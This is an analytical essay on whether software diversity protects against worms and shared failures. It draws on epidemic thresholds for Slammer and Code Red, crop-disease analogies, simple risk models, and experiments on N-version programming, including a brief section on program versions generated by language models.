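The formula so far has no threshold, because it assumes that infected machines stay infected and keep attacking. In practice people clean or disconnect them. If this happens after an average of T seconds, each infected machine finds about r × T victims before then. Epidemiologists call this the basic reproduction number. An outbreak dies out if the number is below 1, which happens when N is less than 2³²/(s × T).

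The formula gives very different results for Slammer and the Code Red worm of 2001. According to Moore and colleagues, Code Red infected more than 359,000 machines, nearly five times as many as Slammer, but its numbers took 37 minutes to double. Code Red had to wait for a reply from each address it tried, whereas Slammer fitted into a single packet and needed no reply. Code Red's doubling time implies only about four probes a second from each infected machine. The table gives the largest vulnerable population in which each worm would have died out, according to the formula.

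| Worm | Vulnerable machines | If removal takes an hour | If removal takes a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Red | about 359,000 | about 320,000 | about 13,000 |
| Slammer | about 75,000 | about 300 | about 12 |

If administrators had removed each infection within an hour, cutting the number of vulnerable machines by little more than a tenth would have stopped Code Red. Stopping Slammer would have required a 250-fold cut. Many sites began blocking Slammer's traffic within an hour, but by then it had reached almost every machine it could, and Moore and colleagues concluded that only automatic defences could respond in time. Diversity can therefore push a slow worm below the epidemic threshold when administrators react quickly, but no realistic division of the market would have done so for Slammer.

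These figures also give a meaning to the "critical threshold" in Geer's definition of a monoculture. The threshold depends on how fast the worm probes and how fast people respond.

Geer drew on the idea of herd immunity, in which enough immune individuals protect the rest. A patched machine and a machine running different software count the same in the formula, because both reduce N. For herd immunity against Slammer, 99.6 percent of the 75,000 machines would have had to be immune, assuming infected machines were removed after an hour. Patching rarely reaches that level. Geer cited the security firm Qualys, which found that administrators patched about half of the remaining unpatched machines in each successive equal interval. At that pace, it takes eight intervals to reach 99.6 percent.

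### Distance and repair

Distance greatly affects how disease spreads in a rice field, but hardly affects a worm that scans addresses at random. The separate fields in Yunnan probably failed because most spores land close to the plant that released them, so a spore in a field of glutinous rice mostly meets more glutinous rice. Alternating the rows changed each plant's neighbours. Slammer was equally likely to reach any vulnerable machine, so mixing the same machines more finely would not have changed N. The arrangement matters more for a worm such as WannaCry, which also searched the local network.

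Gunderloy, a software developer writing in ADTmag, objected that "computers are not potatoes" because programmers can repair them. He argued that potatoes struck by blight are lost, whereas a software maker responds to a worm by starting work on a patch. The difference is real, and organisations can often restore a machine from a clean copy, but it is smaller than he suggested. Breeders also produce resistant plants, though much more slowly, and a patch cannot protect machines that a worm reaches before the patch is installed, as happened with Slammer. Nor can repair recover data that an attacker has stolen.

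### Attackers who plan

According to Geer, Charney objected that virus writers, unlike mutations, think. Geer replied that evolution needs only some process of selection, whatever drives it, and that a thinking opponent's effect was "merely to compress time".

Crop diseases offer some support for this. Blast occurs in races, each able to infect some varieties of rice, and a race that can infect several is the counterpart of a worm with several exploits. In 2005, farmers in the Japanese prefecture of Niigata switched 94,000 hectares to a mixture of nearly identical lines of one popular rice with different resistance genes. *Long-term blast control in high eating quality rice using multilines* (Ishikawa, Kuroda and colleagues, 2022) reports that blast was about 80 percent less severe over the next 15 years than in 2004. This before-and-after comparison has no control group, but blast had also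 been common through the previous decade. To keep ahead of the disease, officials surveyed the local races every year and changed the resistant lines in the mixture every two or three years. If attackers differ from fungi only in evolving faster, defenders could do the same thing on a shorter schedule. It would have to be very short, since the Witty worm of 2004 appeared less than 48 hours after the flaw it used was disclosed.

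Intent also makes it easier to attack more than one kind of target. A fungus has to reach a new combination of abilities through ancestors that each survived, and the combination can make it less fit. Mundt describes mildew from a mixture of two barley varieties that could infect both, but infected each less efficiently than mildew from fields of that variety alone. This loss of fitness does not always occur, and in most models the versatile races eventually take over. An attacker can skip the process by building one worm for two systems, as the Morris worm's author did. Two systems may therefore give less protection against a determined attacker than two varieties give against a fungus, which supports Charney's case against a modest split of the market.

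Attackers also act with purpose. They can target a hospital because it is a hospital, or write a worm that infects everything within minutes and then goes quiet, a possibility that worried Moore and colleagues. Geer's reply also relied on the claim that biological mutation is not random. Biologists generally hold that mutations arise regardless of whether they are useful, and his example, the high mutation rate of the gut bacterium *E. coli*, is consistent with that view.

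The *E. coli* example has another problem. Geer estimated that perhaps 1 percent of the cells in a person's gut are mutants, and argued that some would survive any one threat and repopulate the gut. That kind of diversity preserves a population even when nearly all its members die, but a country that lost 99 percent of its computers would be little helped by the survival of the rest.

### What remains without the biology

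The core of the monoculture argument does not depend on Geer's null hypothesis. A worm with one exploit can infect only the machines that have the flaw, so reducing their number limits the damage even when it does little to slow the worm. The reduction can also end an outbreak if people remove infections quickly enough relative to how fast the worm spreads. This follows from how software and networks work, and the Slammer measurements are better evidence for it than the comparison with potatoes.

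Geer's broader conclusions depend much more on the comparison. He said that all monocultures "live on borrowed time", and that an ecosystem that is losing diversity is on its way to collapse. The worm formula implies neither, and he acknowledged that one species can be hugely abundant in a lasting ecosystem, as wildebeest are in the Serengeti. The rice experiment used varieties that differed in their resistance to the disease, so it does not show that every pair of operating systems will protect each other's users. The formula takes N as given. How far N falls when half the machines switch to another system depends on how many flaws the two systems share, which only evidence from software can show.

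## When diversity lowers risk and when it raises it

Even if three operating systems share no flaws, replacing a single platform with all three can make a disaster either far less likely or almost three times as likely, depending on what counts as a disaster.

### One platform or three

Suppose all of a country's computers run one platform, and each year there is a 5 percent chance that an attack takes over every machine running it. Now suppose the country divides its machines equally among three platforms, each with the same 5 percent risk. The risks are independent, so the takeover of one platform doesn't change the chance that another is taken over.

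All three platforms fall in the same year with probability 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.0125 percent, which is once in 8,000 years, compared with once in 20 years for a single platform. All three survive the year with probability 0.95³, or 85.7 percent, so at least one falls with probability 14.3 percent, or about once in seven years.

| Share of machines lost in a year | One platform | Three independent platforms |
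|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 85.7% |
| One third | 0 | 13.5% |
| Two thirds | 0 | 0.71% |
| All | 5% | 0.0125% |

On average, the country loses 5 percent of its machines a year either way, but with diversity the losses are partial and more frequent rather than total and rare. The 2003 report's claim that diversification limits attacks is therefore true of their size but not their number.

### How harm grows

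Whether this exchange is worthwhile depends on how harm grows with the share of machines lost. Let h(x) be the harm from losing a share x, and count the loss of everything as h(1) = 1. With one platform, the expected harm is 0.05. With three, it is

0.135 × h(1/3) + 0.0071 × h(2/3) + 0.000125.

If harm is proportional to the share of machines lost, the expected harm is also 0.05, and diversity makes no difference. If harm grows as the square of the share, losing a third of the machines does a ninth as much harm as losing all of them, and the expected harm falls to 0.018. If losing any one platform does as much harm as losing all of them, the expected harm rises to 0.143.

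Diversity generally helps when losing a fraction x of the machines causes a smaller fraction, h(x), of the total harm. It hurts when h(x) is greater than x, and it hurts most when a single breach is enough to cause all the harm.

### Wiped disks, stolen secrets and flooded networks

Diversity is most useful against an attack like a disk-wiping worm, because the total harm grows faster than the number of machines wiped. Recovery is harder when many machines go down together, since their owners compete for the same technicians. A hospital can send patients to its neighbour only if the neighbour's computers still work.

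*On market concentration and cybersecurity risk* (Geer, Jardine and Leverett, 2020) cites a median cost of $77,200 for a breach of one organisation and $999,500 for an incident involving several. The second figure is about 13 times the first, but this doesn't prove that harm grows faster than the share lost. If harm were only proportional, an incident that hit 13 similar organisations would also cost 13 times as much as a breach of one.

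Diversity raises the risk of theft when every platform holds a copy of the same secret. Suppose a company keeps the same signing key on servers of all three platforms. A thief needs only one copy, so using three platforms raises the yearly chance of theft from 5 to 14.3 percent. Keeping the key on one platform would be safer. Splitting it so that a thief needed a piece from each of the three would be safer still, lowering the chance to 0.0125 percent.

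Diversity may raise the risk of attacks that need only a small share of machines to flood a network. A reader made this argument in 2004 in a comment under Princeton CITP's *Monoculture Debate*, an account of the debate between Geer and Charney. The reader imagined a market split equally among Windows, Macintosh and Linux, and a worm that captured every machine of one kind and used them to flood the internet with traffic. A few percent of all machines would be enough, so a flaw in any of the three systems could bring the network down. The reader concluded that the world would be "three times more vulnerable", and that the surviving computers would be of little use without a connection.

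The arithmetic supports the objection, although the increase from 5 to 14.3 percent is slightly less than threefold. One respondent accepted the objection for floods but thought diversity would probably still give a little protection against attacks that wipe disks. But if a flood needed half of all machines, an attacker would have to compromise two platforms, and having three would cut the risk from 5 percent to 0.7 percent.

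When the threshold is low, it takes many platforms to lower the risk. Suppose a flood requires 10 percent of all machines to fall in the same year. With 20 equal platforms, two would have to fall, and the probability of that is 26 percent. With 100 platforms, ten would have to fall, and the probability drops to 2.8 percent, which is lower than with a single platform. If the threshold is below 5 percent, the average share lost, adding enough platforms makes a flood almost certain. Slammer infected less than 0.2 percent of the machines on the internet, according to the account of the debate.

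### Diversity within and between organisations

Risk also depends on whether each organisation uses a mixture of systems or different organisations use different ones. Bank regulators have a similar problem, which Beale, Rand and colleagues (2011) studied in *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma*. A bank that spreads its money over many kinds of asset is less likely to fail. But if all banks spread their money in similar ways, they become more likely to fail together, and the economic damage tends to grow faster than the number of failures. In their models, the expected cost depended largely on how much risk the banks took and how much they differed from one another.

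Hospitals could use the three platforms in two ways. If every hospital runs all three and can keep working after losing one, a hospital fails only when at least two platforms fail. There is a 0.7 percent chance of this each year, and it would take down every hospital at once. If each hospital runs only one platform, with a third of hospitals on each, any given hospital has a 5 percent chance of failing in a year, but the chance that all fail together is only 0.0125 percent. A hospital manager would prefer to run all three. A health minister whose main fear was losing every hospital would prefer that each run one, with the hospitals split among the platforms.

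### A shared cause

The 400-fold reduction in the chance of total loss requires complete independence. Suppose a tenth of each platform's risk comes from a cause common to all three, such as a flaw in a library they all use. This cause has a 0.5 percent chance of occurring each year, and it takes down all three platforms. Each platform also has an independent risk of about 4.5 percent, so the chance of all three going down separately is 0.045³, or about 0.009 percent. The total chance of losing all three is then about 0.51 percent, so diversity reduces it only about tenfold.

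| Part of each platform's risk that is shared | Chance of losing all three | Reduction compared with one platform | Chance of losing at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0125% | 400-fold | 14.3% |
| 1% | 0.06% | 80-fold | 14.2% |
| 10% | 0.51% | 10-fold | 13.4% |
| 50% | 2.5% | 2-fold | 9.8% |

Adding platforms cannot bring the risk of total loss below the risk from the cause they share. When a tenth of the risk is shared, a second platform cuts the chance of total loss from 5 percent to 0.7 percent, and a third cuts it to 0.51 percent, but no number of platforms can cut it below 0.5 percent. Finding and replacing the shared component would therefore help more than adding a fourth platform. How much of their risk real products share has to be measured.

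A shared cause of failure reduces the benefit of diversity but does not make diversity harmful. If each platform's total risk stays at 5 percent, the average share lost is also 5 percent, however often the platforms fail together. As long as harm grows faster than the share lost, three platforms are never worse than one.

### Weak alternatives

This changes if the new platforms are less secure than the old one. *Quantifying Cybersecurity Effectiveness of Software Diversity* (Chen, Garcia-Lebron and colleagues, 2021) simulates attacks on an imaginary office network of 2,003 computers. It represents the network as a graph whose points are applications and the individual functions of libraries and operating systems. The links show which pieces of software call one another and which programs communicate between computers. Each piece of software has a set probability of containing a flaw.

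The simulated attacker first breaks into some of the vulnerable programs exposed to the outside. From there it tries to take over the operating system underneath and move to other computers. The researchers measured the share of applications it ended up controlling, averaged over 100 runs.

When every computer ran an operating system with a 20 percent chance of being flawed, the attacker took 36.9 percent of the applications. When about half the computers ran a second system with a 40 percent chance, the figure rose to 45.1 percent. By contrast, moving about half the computers from a browser with a 40 percent chance of being flawed to one with a 20 percent chance lowered the damage from 40.8 to 38.9 percent. In both experiments, the damage to the mixed network was between the damage to the two uniform ones.

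The researchers also tried ten separately written versions of every program. The damage hardly changed when each version was as likely to be flawed as the original, but it was 1.5 times as great when each was twice as likely to be flawed as a well-made single product. Flaw rates could easily rise that much in practice, because writing ten versions costs more than writing one and leaves less money to write each carefully.

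Chen and colleagues concluded that diversity does not necessarily improve security, but this result depends heavily on their choice of measure. The average share lost stayed the same in the three-platform example. A simulation that reports only this average will tend to show an effect from the quality of the software but not from its variety, at least when the attacker can exploit every flaw. However, when the researchers varied how many exploits the attacker had, damage jumped suddenly in the uniform network as the number grew, but rose smoothly in the diverse one.

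Their most favourable result has a similar problem. Diversifying the applications, libraries and operating systems together cut the damage by 39 percent, but the diversified software was half as likely to be flawed as the software it replaced, and the attacker could again exploit every flaw. The lower flaw rate could explain the whole reduction.

Stronger evidence for diversity comes from the runs in which the attacker had only two exploits for each program. Each version had a 20 percent chance of being flawed, so having up to ten versions made little difference, because only about two of the ten were vulnerable and the attacker could exploit both. Among 100 versions, about 20 were vulnerable, but the attacker could still exploit only two. Most of the benefit came before 60 versions, as expected, since two exploits reach 10 percent of the copies when there are 20 versions, 3.3 percent when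 there are 60 and 2 percent when there are 100. No market offers dozens of separately written operating systems, so having that many versions is realistic only if a computer generates the variation.

The simulation uses an invented network and invented rules for which functions call which, and nobody in it patches or disconnects anything during the attack. The comparisons between runs are therefore more informative than the percentages.

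In the three-platform example, if harm grows as the square of the share lost, diversity stops reducing expected harm when the two new platforms each have a yearly risk of about 16 percent. Suppose each has a 20 percent risk, four times that of the original. The average share lost triples to 15 percent, and the chance of losing at least one platform rises to 39 percent. The chance of losing all three is 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.2 percent, which is still 25 times lower than the chance of losing everything with one platform. But the expected harm is 0.063, compared with 0.05 for the single platform.

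### When risk depends on popularity

A platform's risk may also depend on its market share. The 2020 article by Geer and colleagues cites a model by O'Donnell in which rational attackers ignore the Mac until it has at least a sixth of the market, even if it is no more secure than Windows. If three platforms split the market equally, each would be above that threshold, and users of a once-rare system would lose this protection.

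But with three platforms, each exploit would reach fewer machines and earn the attacker less. If attackers cut their efforts enough that each platform's risk fell from 5 percent to a third of that, the chance of losing at least one would be 4.9 percent, about the same as with a single platform. Diversity would then not raise the risk even for a secret copied onto all three.

Size can also improve defence. An antivirus company with many customers sees new malicious programs sooner and can use what it learns from one customer to protect the rest. But a large provider also attracts more attacks. The article illustrates this with made-up figures: a provider repels 99.9 percent of attacks and a small firm repels 75 percent. If the small firm expects one attack, it is safer relying on the provider only if the provider faces no more than 287, because 0.999²⁸⁷ is about 0.75. The calculation assumes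 that a single successful attack on the provider exposes every customer, which a provider can try to prevent by keeping its customers' systems separate.

### Measuring diversity

Hernandez-Castro and Rossman applied an ecological measure to software to calculate an effective number of platforms. Two platforms with 25 and 75 percent of the market count as 1.75 platforms. The 500 fastest supercomputers in June 2013 had an effective number of only 1.27, lower than that of desktop computers, even though their dominant system was free and open-source.

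Economists more often use the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared market shares in percent. It reaches 10,000 for a monopoly, and the 2020 article describes markets above 2,500 as very concentrated. The desktop shares that Hernandez-Castro and Rossman used give about 8,430. Three platforms with equal shares would score 3,333 and still count as very concentrated.

The index has a direct connection to risk. Write each share as a fraction w, and let S be the sum of the squares w². If the platforms are independent, each has risk p, and harm is the square of the share lost, then

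expected harm = p² + p(1 − p) × S.

For three equal platforms with a 5 percent risk, S is 1/3 and the formula gives 0.018, as before. For the 2013 desktop market it gives 0.043, only slightly below the 0.05 of a complete monoculture.

Both measures use only market shares, so they leave out how secure each platform is and which machines run it. For three platforms with equal shares, both measures equal three in every row of the shared-cause table, although the chance of total loss ranges from 0.0125 to 2.5 percent across those rows.

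Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *Network Diversity*, complained that most work on the subject used "intuitive and imprecise notions of diversity". They proposed a metric that estimates the average effort an attacker would need to compromise a particular network. *Improving ICS Cyber Resilience through Optimal Diversification of Network Resources* (2018), which deals with industrial control systems, adapts the metric to account for how similar the products' vulnerabilities are. The resulting score is always below 1 and rises with diversity.

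Chen and colleagues measure shared flaws more simply. If N versions of a program each have one flaw, and an attacker needs M different exploits to break them all, the correlation is 1 − M/N. For example, if an attacker needs five exploits to break ten versions, the correlation is 0.5. Such measures reflect what determines the risk better than market shares do, but they are hard to calculate for real products because many of the flaws are still undiscovered.

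## Whether different implementations fail independently

Engineers who built computers for aircraft and nuclear plants asked whether separately written programs fail independently long before anyone applied the monoculture argument to Microsoft. From the late 1970s, some of them advocated N-version programming, in which N teams write a program from the same specification without consulting one another. The computer runs every version on each input and uses the majority answer. In experiments, versions failed together much more often than they would if their failures were independent, but still less often than a single version failed.

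### Twenty-seven versions of one program

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes the best-known test. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a Pascal program from the same specification. The task, which came from an aerospace company, was to decide from radar echoes whether to launch a missile interceptor. This meant checking 15 geometric conditions, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given size. The students could consult any book but could not discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, and the researchers used a different 200 for each program so that the tests would not remove the same faults from all of them.

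They then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs. They compared each program's 241 results per input with those of a 28th program, which had already gone through several million tests in an earlier study. Any discrepancy counted as a failure.

The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, the average one failed on about 700 inputs in a million, and the worst failed on 9,656. If failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 127 of the million inputs. They failed together on 1,255, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed at once. The result was 100 standard deviations from the value expected under independence, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99 percent level.

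This comparison understates the dependence because it counts each input only once, even when eight programs, and therefore 28 pairs, failed on it. Counting every pair separately gives 4,550 joint failures, about 36 times the roughly 128 expected if the programs failed independently.

Versions written in different states also failed together, so a shared classroom was not the cause. Version 8, from Virginia, failed 323 times, and version 20, from California, failed on every one of those inputs. If their failures had been independent, they would probably have shared none. Other pairs failed almost independently. Version 22, the least reliable, failed together with version 6 on 15 inputs, compared with about 11 expected by chance.

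About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is zero or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer dealt with only one of these cases. This made one version fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first version also failed on all 37 of those inputs. Programs that shared a mistake did not always fail together. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers when rounding matters. Each of their programs failed between 71 and 206 times as a result, but the fault made two or more of them fail on the same input only eight times.

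Diversity still helped a great deal. The published counts imply that a vote among three randomly chosen programs would have failed on about 37 inputs in a million, a 19-fold improvement on the average single program. If the programs had failed independently, the figure would have been about one in a million. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini warn in *Modelling software design diversity* (2001) that these are averages, and that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

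### The objections and the reply

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, the leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students criticised the experiment for years. Knight and Leveson quote and answer the objections one by one in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990).

One complaint was that students had written the programs casually, with no prescribed development method and too little testing. Knight and Leveson replied that their programs failed far less often than those in the UCLA experiments for which failure rates had been published, though they admitted that one of those experiments may have used deliberately difficult inputs. They also pointed to a participant with more than ten years of professional experience whose program's failures correlated with those of a student with no professional experience.

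The critics also said that a more disciplined process gave different results. In a UCLA study of flight control software, six teams using six programming languages removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair was identical. Later testing found five more faults, including another identical pair. Knight and Leveson answered that the study had never tested whether the programs failed on the same inputs. Different faults can cause such failures, as they often had in Knight and Leveson's own experiment. They also argued that UCLA's 64-page specification dictated the algorithms in such detail that the six programs had almost the same design.

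The best evidence supporting Knight and Leveson came from a NASA project in which four universities wrote 20 versions of a program using a method close to UCLA's. The group that analysed the results included John Kelly, one of the critics, and it also rejected the claim that versions fail independently. The project was not entirely separate from the earlier work, since Knight's university took part and the project's leader, David Eckhardt, had already published a theory of why such failures coincide.

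However, the critics were partly right about process. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) compares nine experiments and finds fewer shared faults in later ones, which controlled the specification and the handling of programmers' questions more tightly. In one of these, again on flight control, 11 of 12 versions had no known fault after the second acceptance test. After the first, a vote among three versions was on average 13 times as reliable as a single version. Bishop reports that voting improved reliability by a factor of only 4 for the NASA programs, although the failure rates in Knight and Leveson's reply imply about 30. Careful development therefore seems to reduce the number of shared faults, but none of these results shows that the remaining failures are independent.

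Knight and Leveson claimed less than their critics supposed. They rejected the assumption that programs fail independently for one small problem, with programs of at most about a thousand lines, and said that the result might not extend to other problems. They said that calculations based on independence would overstate the benefit of diversity, not that diversity was useless.

### Why separate efforts fail together

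Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that programs can fail together even when their authors have had no contact of any kind. Imagine everyone who might write the program, and let θ(x) be the share of their programs that would fail on input x. If one picks two of these programs at random, both fail on that input with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all the inputs that users supply gives

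E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ),

where E means the average and Var the variance, a measure of how much θ differs from input to input. The first term on the right is the joint failure rate under independence. The second is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. Some inputs are bound to be harder than others, so one program's failure is a sign that the input is hard and that the other program is more likely to fail too.

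Suppose 1 percent of inputs are hard, each causing a tenth of all versions to fail, and the rest cause no failures. A single version fails on 0.1 percent of inputs. If versions failed independently, two would fail together on one input in a million. But both can fail only on the hard inputs, where they do so with probability 0.1 × 0.1. The joint failure rate is 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 10,000, which is 100 times the rate under independence. Whenever the hard inputs all defeat the same share of versions, the joint failure rate equals the rate under independence divided by the fraction of inputs that are hard.

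Adding a third version reduces the chance that all fail by another factor of ten. If the versions failed independently, it would reduce the chance by a factor of a thousand. The smaller reduction is still better than when every platform shares a flaw, because more versions then cannot lower the risk of total loss below a certain level.

Versions can fail on the same inputs even when those inputs involve no difficult ideas. Bishop describes a mechanism he calls error masking. Suppose a program raises an alarm if any one of many conditions is true, and two versions each miscalculate one of the conditions. While any other condition is true, the alarm sounds anyway and hides the mistake. Both mistakes become visible only when all the other conditions are false. If that is so for 1 percent of inputs, visible failures coincide 100 times as often as independence predicts, even when the mistakes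 themselves are independent. The launch program had many such conditions. Bishop estimated that masking could multiply its joint failures by ten to a hundred, enough to account for the factor of 36, and he thought the program might be something of a worst case.

All of this assumes that inputs arrive by chance, as they would from a radar, but an attacker looks for the hard ones. In the example above, two versions both fail on a given hard input with probability one in 100, so an attacker who tries many hard inputs will probably find one that defeats both. For security, whether two programs ever fail together may therefore matter more than how often they do. In Knight and Leveson's data, of the 162 possible pairings of a Virginia program with a California program, 126 never failed on the same input and 36 did so at least once. Most of these failures would not have helped an intruder, because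 a wrong answer is not necessarily a vulnerability. Still, the count suggests that two separately written programs often share no exploitable flaw, but that nobody should assume this of a particular pair.

### Forcing the versions to differ

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all the programmers come from one population and work in whatever way they like. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, considered what happens if a manager makes one team use method A and another method B, so that each method has its own hard inputs. The joint failure rate is then

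E[θA θB] = E[θA] × E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB).

The covariance, Cov, is positive if inputs that are hard under one method tend to be hard under the other, and negative if they tend to be easy under the other. Because a covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative, two versions written by different methods can in theory fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

In the earlier example, suppose 1 percent of inputs are hard for method B too, though not necessarily the same inputs, and each defeats a tenth of B's versions. If none of these inputs is hard for method A, a version from A and a version from B never fail together. If half of them are, the two fail together half as often as two versions built by the same method. To match independence, only one in a hundred of B's hard inputs could also be hard for A. Forced diversity is therefore likely to help, but it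 matches independence only when the methods share almost no hard inputs.

Littlewood and Miller estimated the covariance from two sets of experimental data. It was positive for Knight and Leveson's programs and negative in an experiment in which researchers had planted errors, which Littlewood and colleagues call a rather contrived case. Bishop reports a more natural case. In two reactor-protection programs, a fault in the first always produced a 1 in place of a 0, and a fault in the corresponding part of the second always produced a 0 in place of a 1. Whichever value was correct, one of the programs gave it, so the two could never be wrong together.

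Many visible differences between implementations do not make them fail independently. According to Bishop, programming language had little to do with how many faults the versions shared. Similarly, the Yunnan rice varieties protected one another only if they differed in resistance to the disease.

Combining two methods can make joint failures more common if the second method is less reliable. Suppose versions written by method B fail half the time on a quarter of the inputs that are hard for method A, and handle the other three-quarters correctly. A version by each method will then fail together on 0.0125 percent of inputs, compared with 0.01 percent for two versions by method A.

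Littlewood's *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* applies the same reasoning to hardware. If components' failure rates vary with operating conditions, they fail together more often than they would if they failed independently. Deliberately making the components different can again reduce or even reverse this effect.

Nobody can calculate the covariance for a new pair of products from a description of how their makers worked, so the joint failure rate has to be measured. Measuring it is practical only for modest reliability targets. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that 99 percent confidence in a failure rate below one in a thousand takes about 4,600 tests without a failure, and each tenfold reduction in the target rate takes ten times as many tests. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that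 no experiment could justify assuming independence at the extreme reliability expected of life-critical systems.

### Vulnerabilities in real products

Competing operating systems differ far more than 27 student programs do, since they come from organisations with their own designs and histories. Researchers have therefore looked for shared flaws in public vulnerability lists.

Hernandez-Castro and Rossman summarise two such studies. Garcia, Bessani and colleagues examined 2,270 vulnerabilities reported over 18 years in 11 operating systems, and concluded that a service could be much more secure if its copies ran on different systems. The best combination of four was OpenBSD, Debian, Solaris and Windows 2003, whichever type of vulnerability mattered most. Han, Gao and Deng studied more than 6,000 vulnerabilities published in 2007 to see how well an organisation could protect itself by combining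 existing products, and also reported encouraging results.

*The Multiple Facets of Software Diversity* (Baudry and Monperrus, 2014) reports that in tests of off-the-shelf database and web servers, different products had very few failures in common. It also describes a system that checked 7,220 malicious programs with several antivirus products at once and detected 98 percent of them. The system did better than a single product in 35 percent of cases.

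This evidence bears more directly on the monoculture argument than Knight and Leveson's, but it depends on what the vulnerability lists contain. Garcia and colleagues used the National Vulnerability Database, maintained by the American standards agency NIST, which includes only flaws that somebody found and reported. If researchers examine Windows closely and Solaris hardly at all, a shared flaw may be listed only under Windows. An entry may also name a library without naming every product that includes it. Both problems make products look more independent than they are.

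Counting shared vulnerability entries can also overstate how often the same attack would compromise two operating systems. An entry that lists both systems shows that they share a flaw, but an exploit often depends on details such as where a program keeps its data in memory, so code that breaks into one system may only crash the other.

There are 330 ways to choose four systems from 11, and the group with the fewest shared flaws in past records is likely to owe part of its lead to luck. Its members would probably share more flaws in the future than those records suggest.

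Geer was concerned about vulnerabilities that had not been made public. In his debate with Charney, he noted that every worldwide outbreak so far had used flaws that were already public. He argued that choosing a monoculture was a bet against the unknown ones, since nobody can patch a flaw that only an attacker knows about. A study of published flaws is relevant to that argument only if different implementations share unpublished flaws to a similar degree.

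### Causes that product names conceal

Products from different makers can still share a cause of failure, often the specification. In one reactor experiment that Bishop reviews, only 12 of the 104 faults came from the specification, but after acceptance testing it accounted for 10 of the remaining 18. Testing had removed most of the programmers' own errors but few of those that came from the specification. In another experiment, experienced teams in England, Norway and Finland wrote three versions of a reactor-protection program. Comparing the finished programs revealed seven faults, all caused by omissions or ambiguities in the requirements, and two of these faults were common to two versions.

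A mistake in a shared tool can also put the same flaw into separately written programs. This can happen with a compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions. Even the programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment shared a function for comparing numbers, which the researchers gave to every student. It deliberately ignored small differences so that harmless differences in rounding would not count as failures, and this was part of the reason that comparing cosines gave a different result from comparing angles.

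Training and habit also matter, for testers as well as programmers. Knight and Leveson cite a study in which extensive testing of eight programs was unlikely to reveal the faults that caused joint failures. They thought this made sense because people who design tests probably overlook the same cases as people who write programs.

Sometimes the task itself makes failures coincide. Two of the NASA programs had different faults in the part that decides which sensors have broken. Both programs were likely to fail at the moment a sensor broke, so their failures came in bursts at the same time.

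Companies can come to share a component without agreeing to do so. Geer's example is ASN.1, the notation behind the network-management protocol SNMP. According to Geer, nearly all the companies using it relied on one compiler to turn the notation into code, and this code handles incoming network messages, including those from an attacker. A buyer who chose equipment from three manufacturers for diversity could therefore have received the same flaw three times, and no measure based on market shares would have revealed it.

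Geer did not list the products or count the machines affected, so it is unclear how much of the problem came from shared code and how much from separate programmers misreading the same complicated notation. Both are likely when a task is hard. Many programmers get hard tasks wrong, so their programs tend to fail together, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model. Companies also prefer to buy or borrow solutions to hard tasks, and then their products all contain the same flaw. Both problems probably affect cryptography and the reading of complicated file formats today.

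### Programs written by language models

Cost always limited N-version programming, since N versions cost around N times as much as one. The Shape of Code's blog post *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that large language models have made programs much cheaper to write, so people have begun using them to generate many versions of a program.

Versions that cost little to produce may still fail together. Programs that one model generates from the same request are much like Eckhardt and Lee's random draws from a single population. Adding versions to a majority vote makes failure less likely on inputs where fewer than half of the model's programs fail, but more likely where more than half do. Suppose 10 percent of the programs fail on one input and 60 percent fail on another. With three versions, the chance that most of them fail drops from 10 to 2.8 percent on the first input,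 but rises from 60 to 65 percent on the second. With 101 versions, it is almost zero on the first and about 98 percent on the second.

Using several models is a form of forced diversity, and its value depends on the covariance between their failures. Developers train their models on much of the same public code, which is a reason to expect the models to share many hard inputs. The same applies when one model checks another's work, so a reviewer that catches 90 percent of all faults may catch far fewer of those the first model tends to make.

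The overlap is at least easier to measure than before. Littlewood and Miller's estimates needed dozens of programs written by known methods, and in 2001 Littlewood and colleagues wrote that such samples would never be available outside an experiment. A developer can now generate a hundred versions with each of two models, run them all on the same inputs, and compare the number of joint failures with the number expected if the versions failed independently. Like Knight and Leveson's test, this one needs a reliable source of correct answers and would cover random inputs, not the ones an attacker would choose.

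## The critics' objections and how later events bear on them

Critics of *CyberInsecurity* doubted that as many machines shared flaws as the paper claimed, or that an affordable amount of diversity would help much, though few denied that one exploit can reach every machine with the same flaw. Some argued that uniformity made computers safer. WannaCry in 2017 and a faulty security update in 2024 tested these objections, and AI systems that can find software flaws have since strengthened one of them.

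### Variety among Windows machines

Marcus Ranum thought a monoculture would require every system to have the same programs, security policy, antivirus product and patches. In the essay that Geer quoted in his debate with Charney, Ranum wrote that this "simply isn't going to happen". Ranum (2005) still called the whole concept ridiculous in a post to a firewall mailing list.

The differences he listed do protect some machines. O'Grady pointed out that Blaster, a worm that attacked Windows in August 2003, did relatively little harm to organisations that had installed the patch or put a firewall on each computer. Combining such differences reduces the share of vulnerable machines further. Suppose 90 percent of computers run Windows, 30 percent of those lack a patch, and a worm can get through the firewalls to 20 percent of the unpatched ones. The worm can then infect only 5.4 percent of all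 computers.

But a worm can do great damage with far less than 90 percent. *Risks of Monoculture*, a column in *Communications of the ACM*, reports that Blaster infected more than 1.4 million computers in under a month, despite the variety Ranum described. Geer's threshold criterion already allows for that variety.

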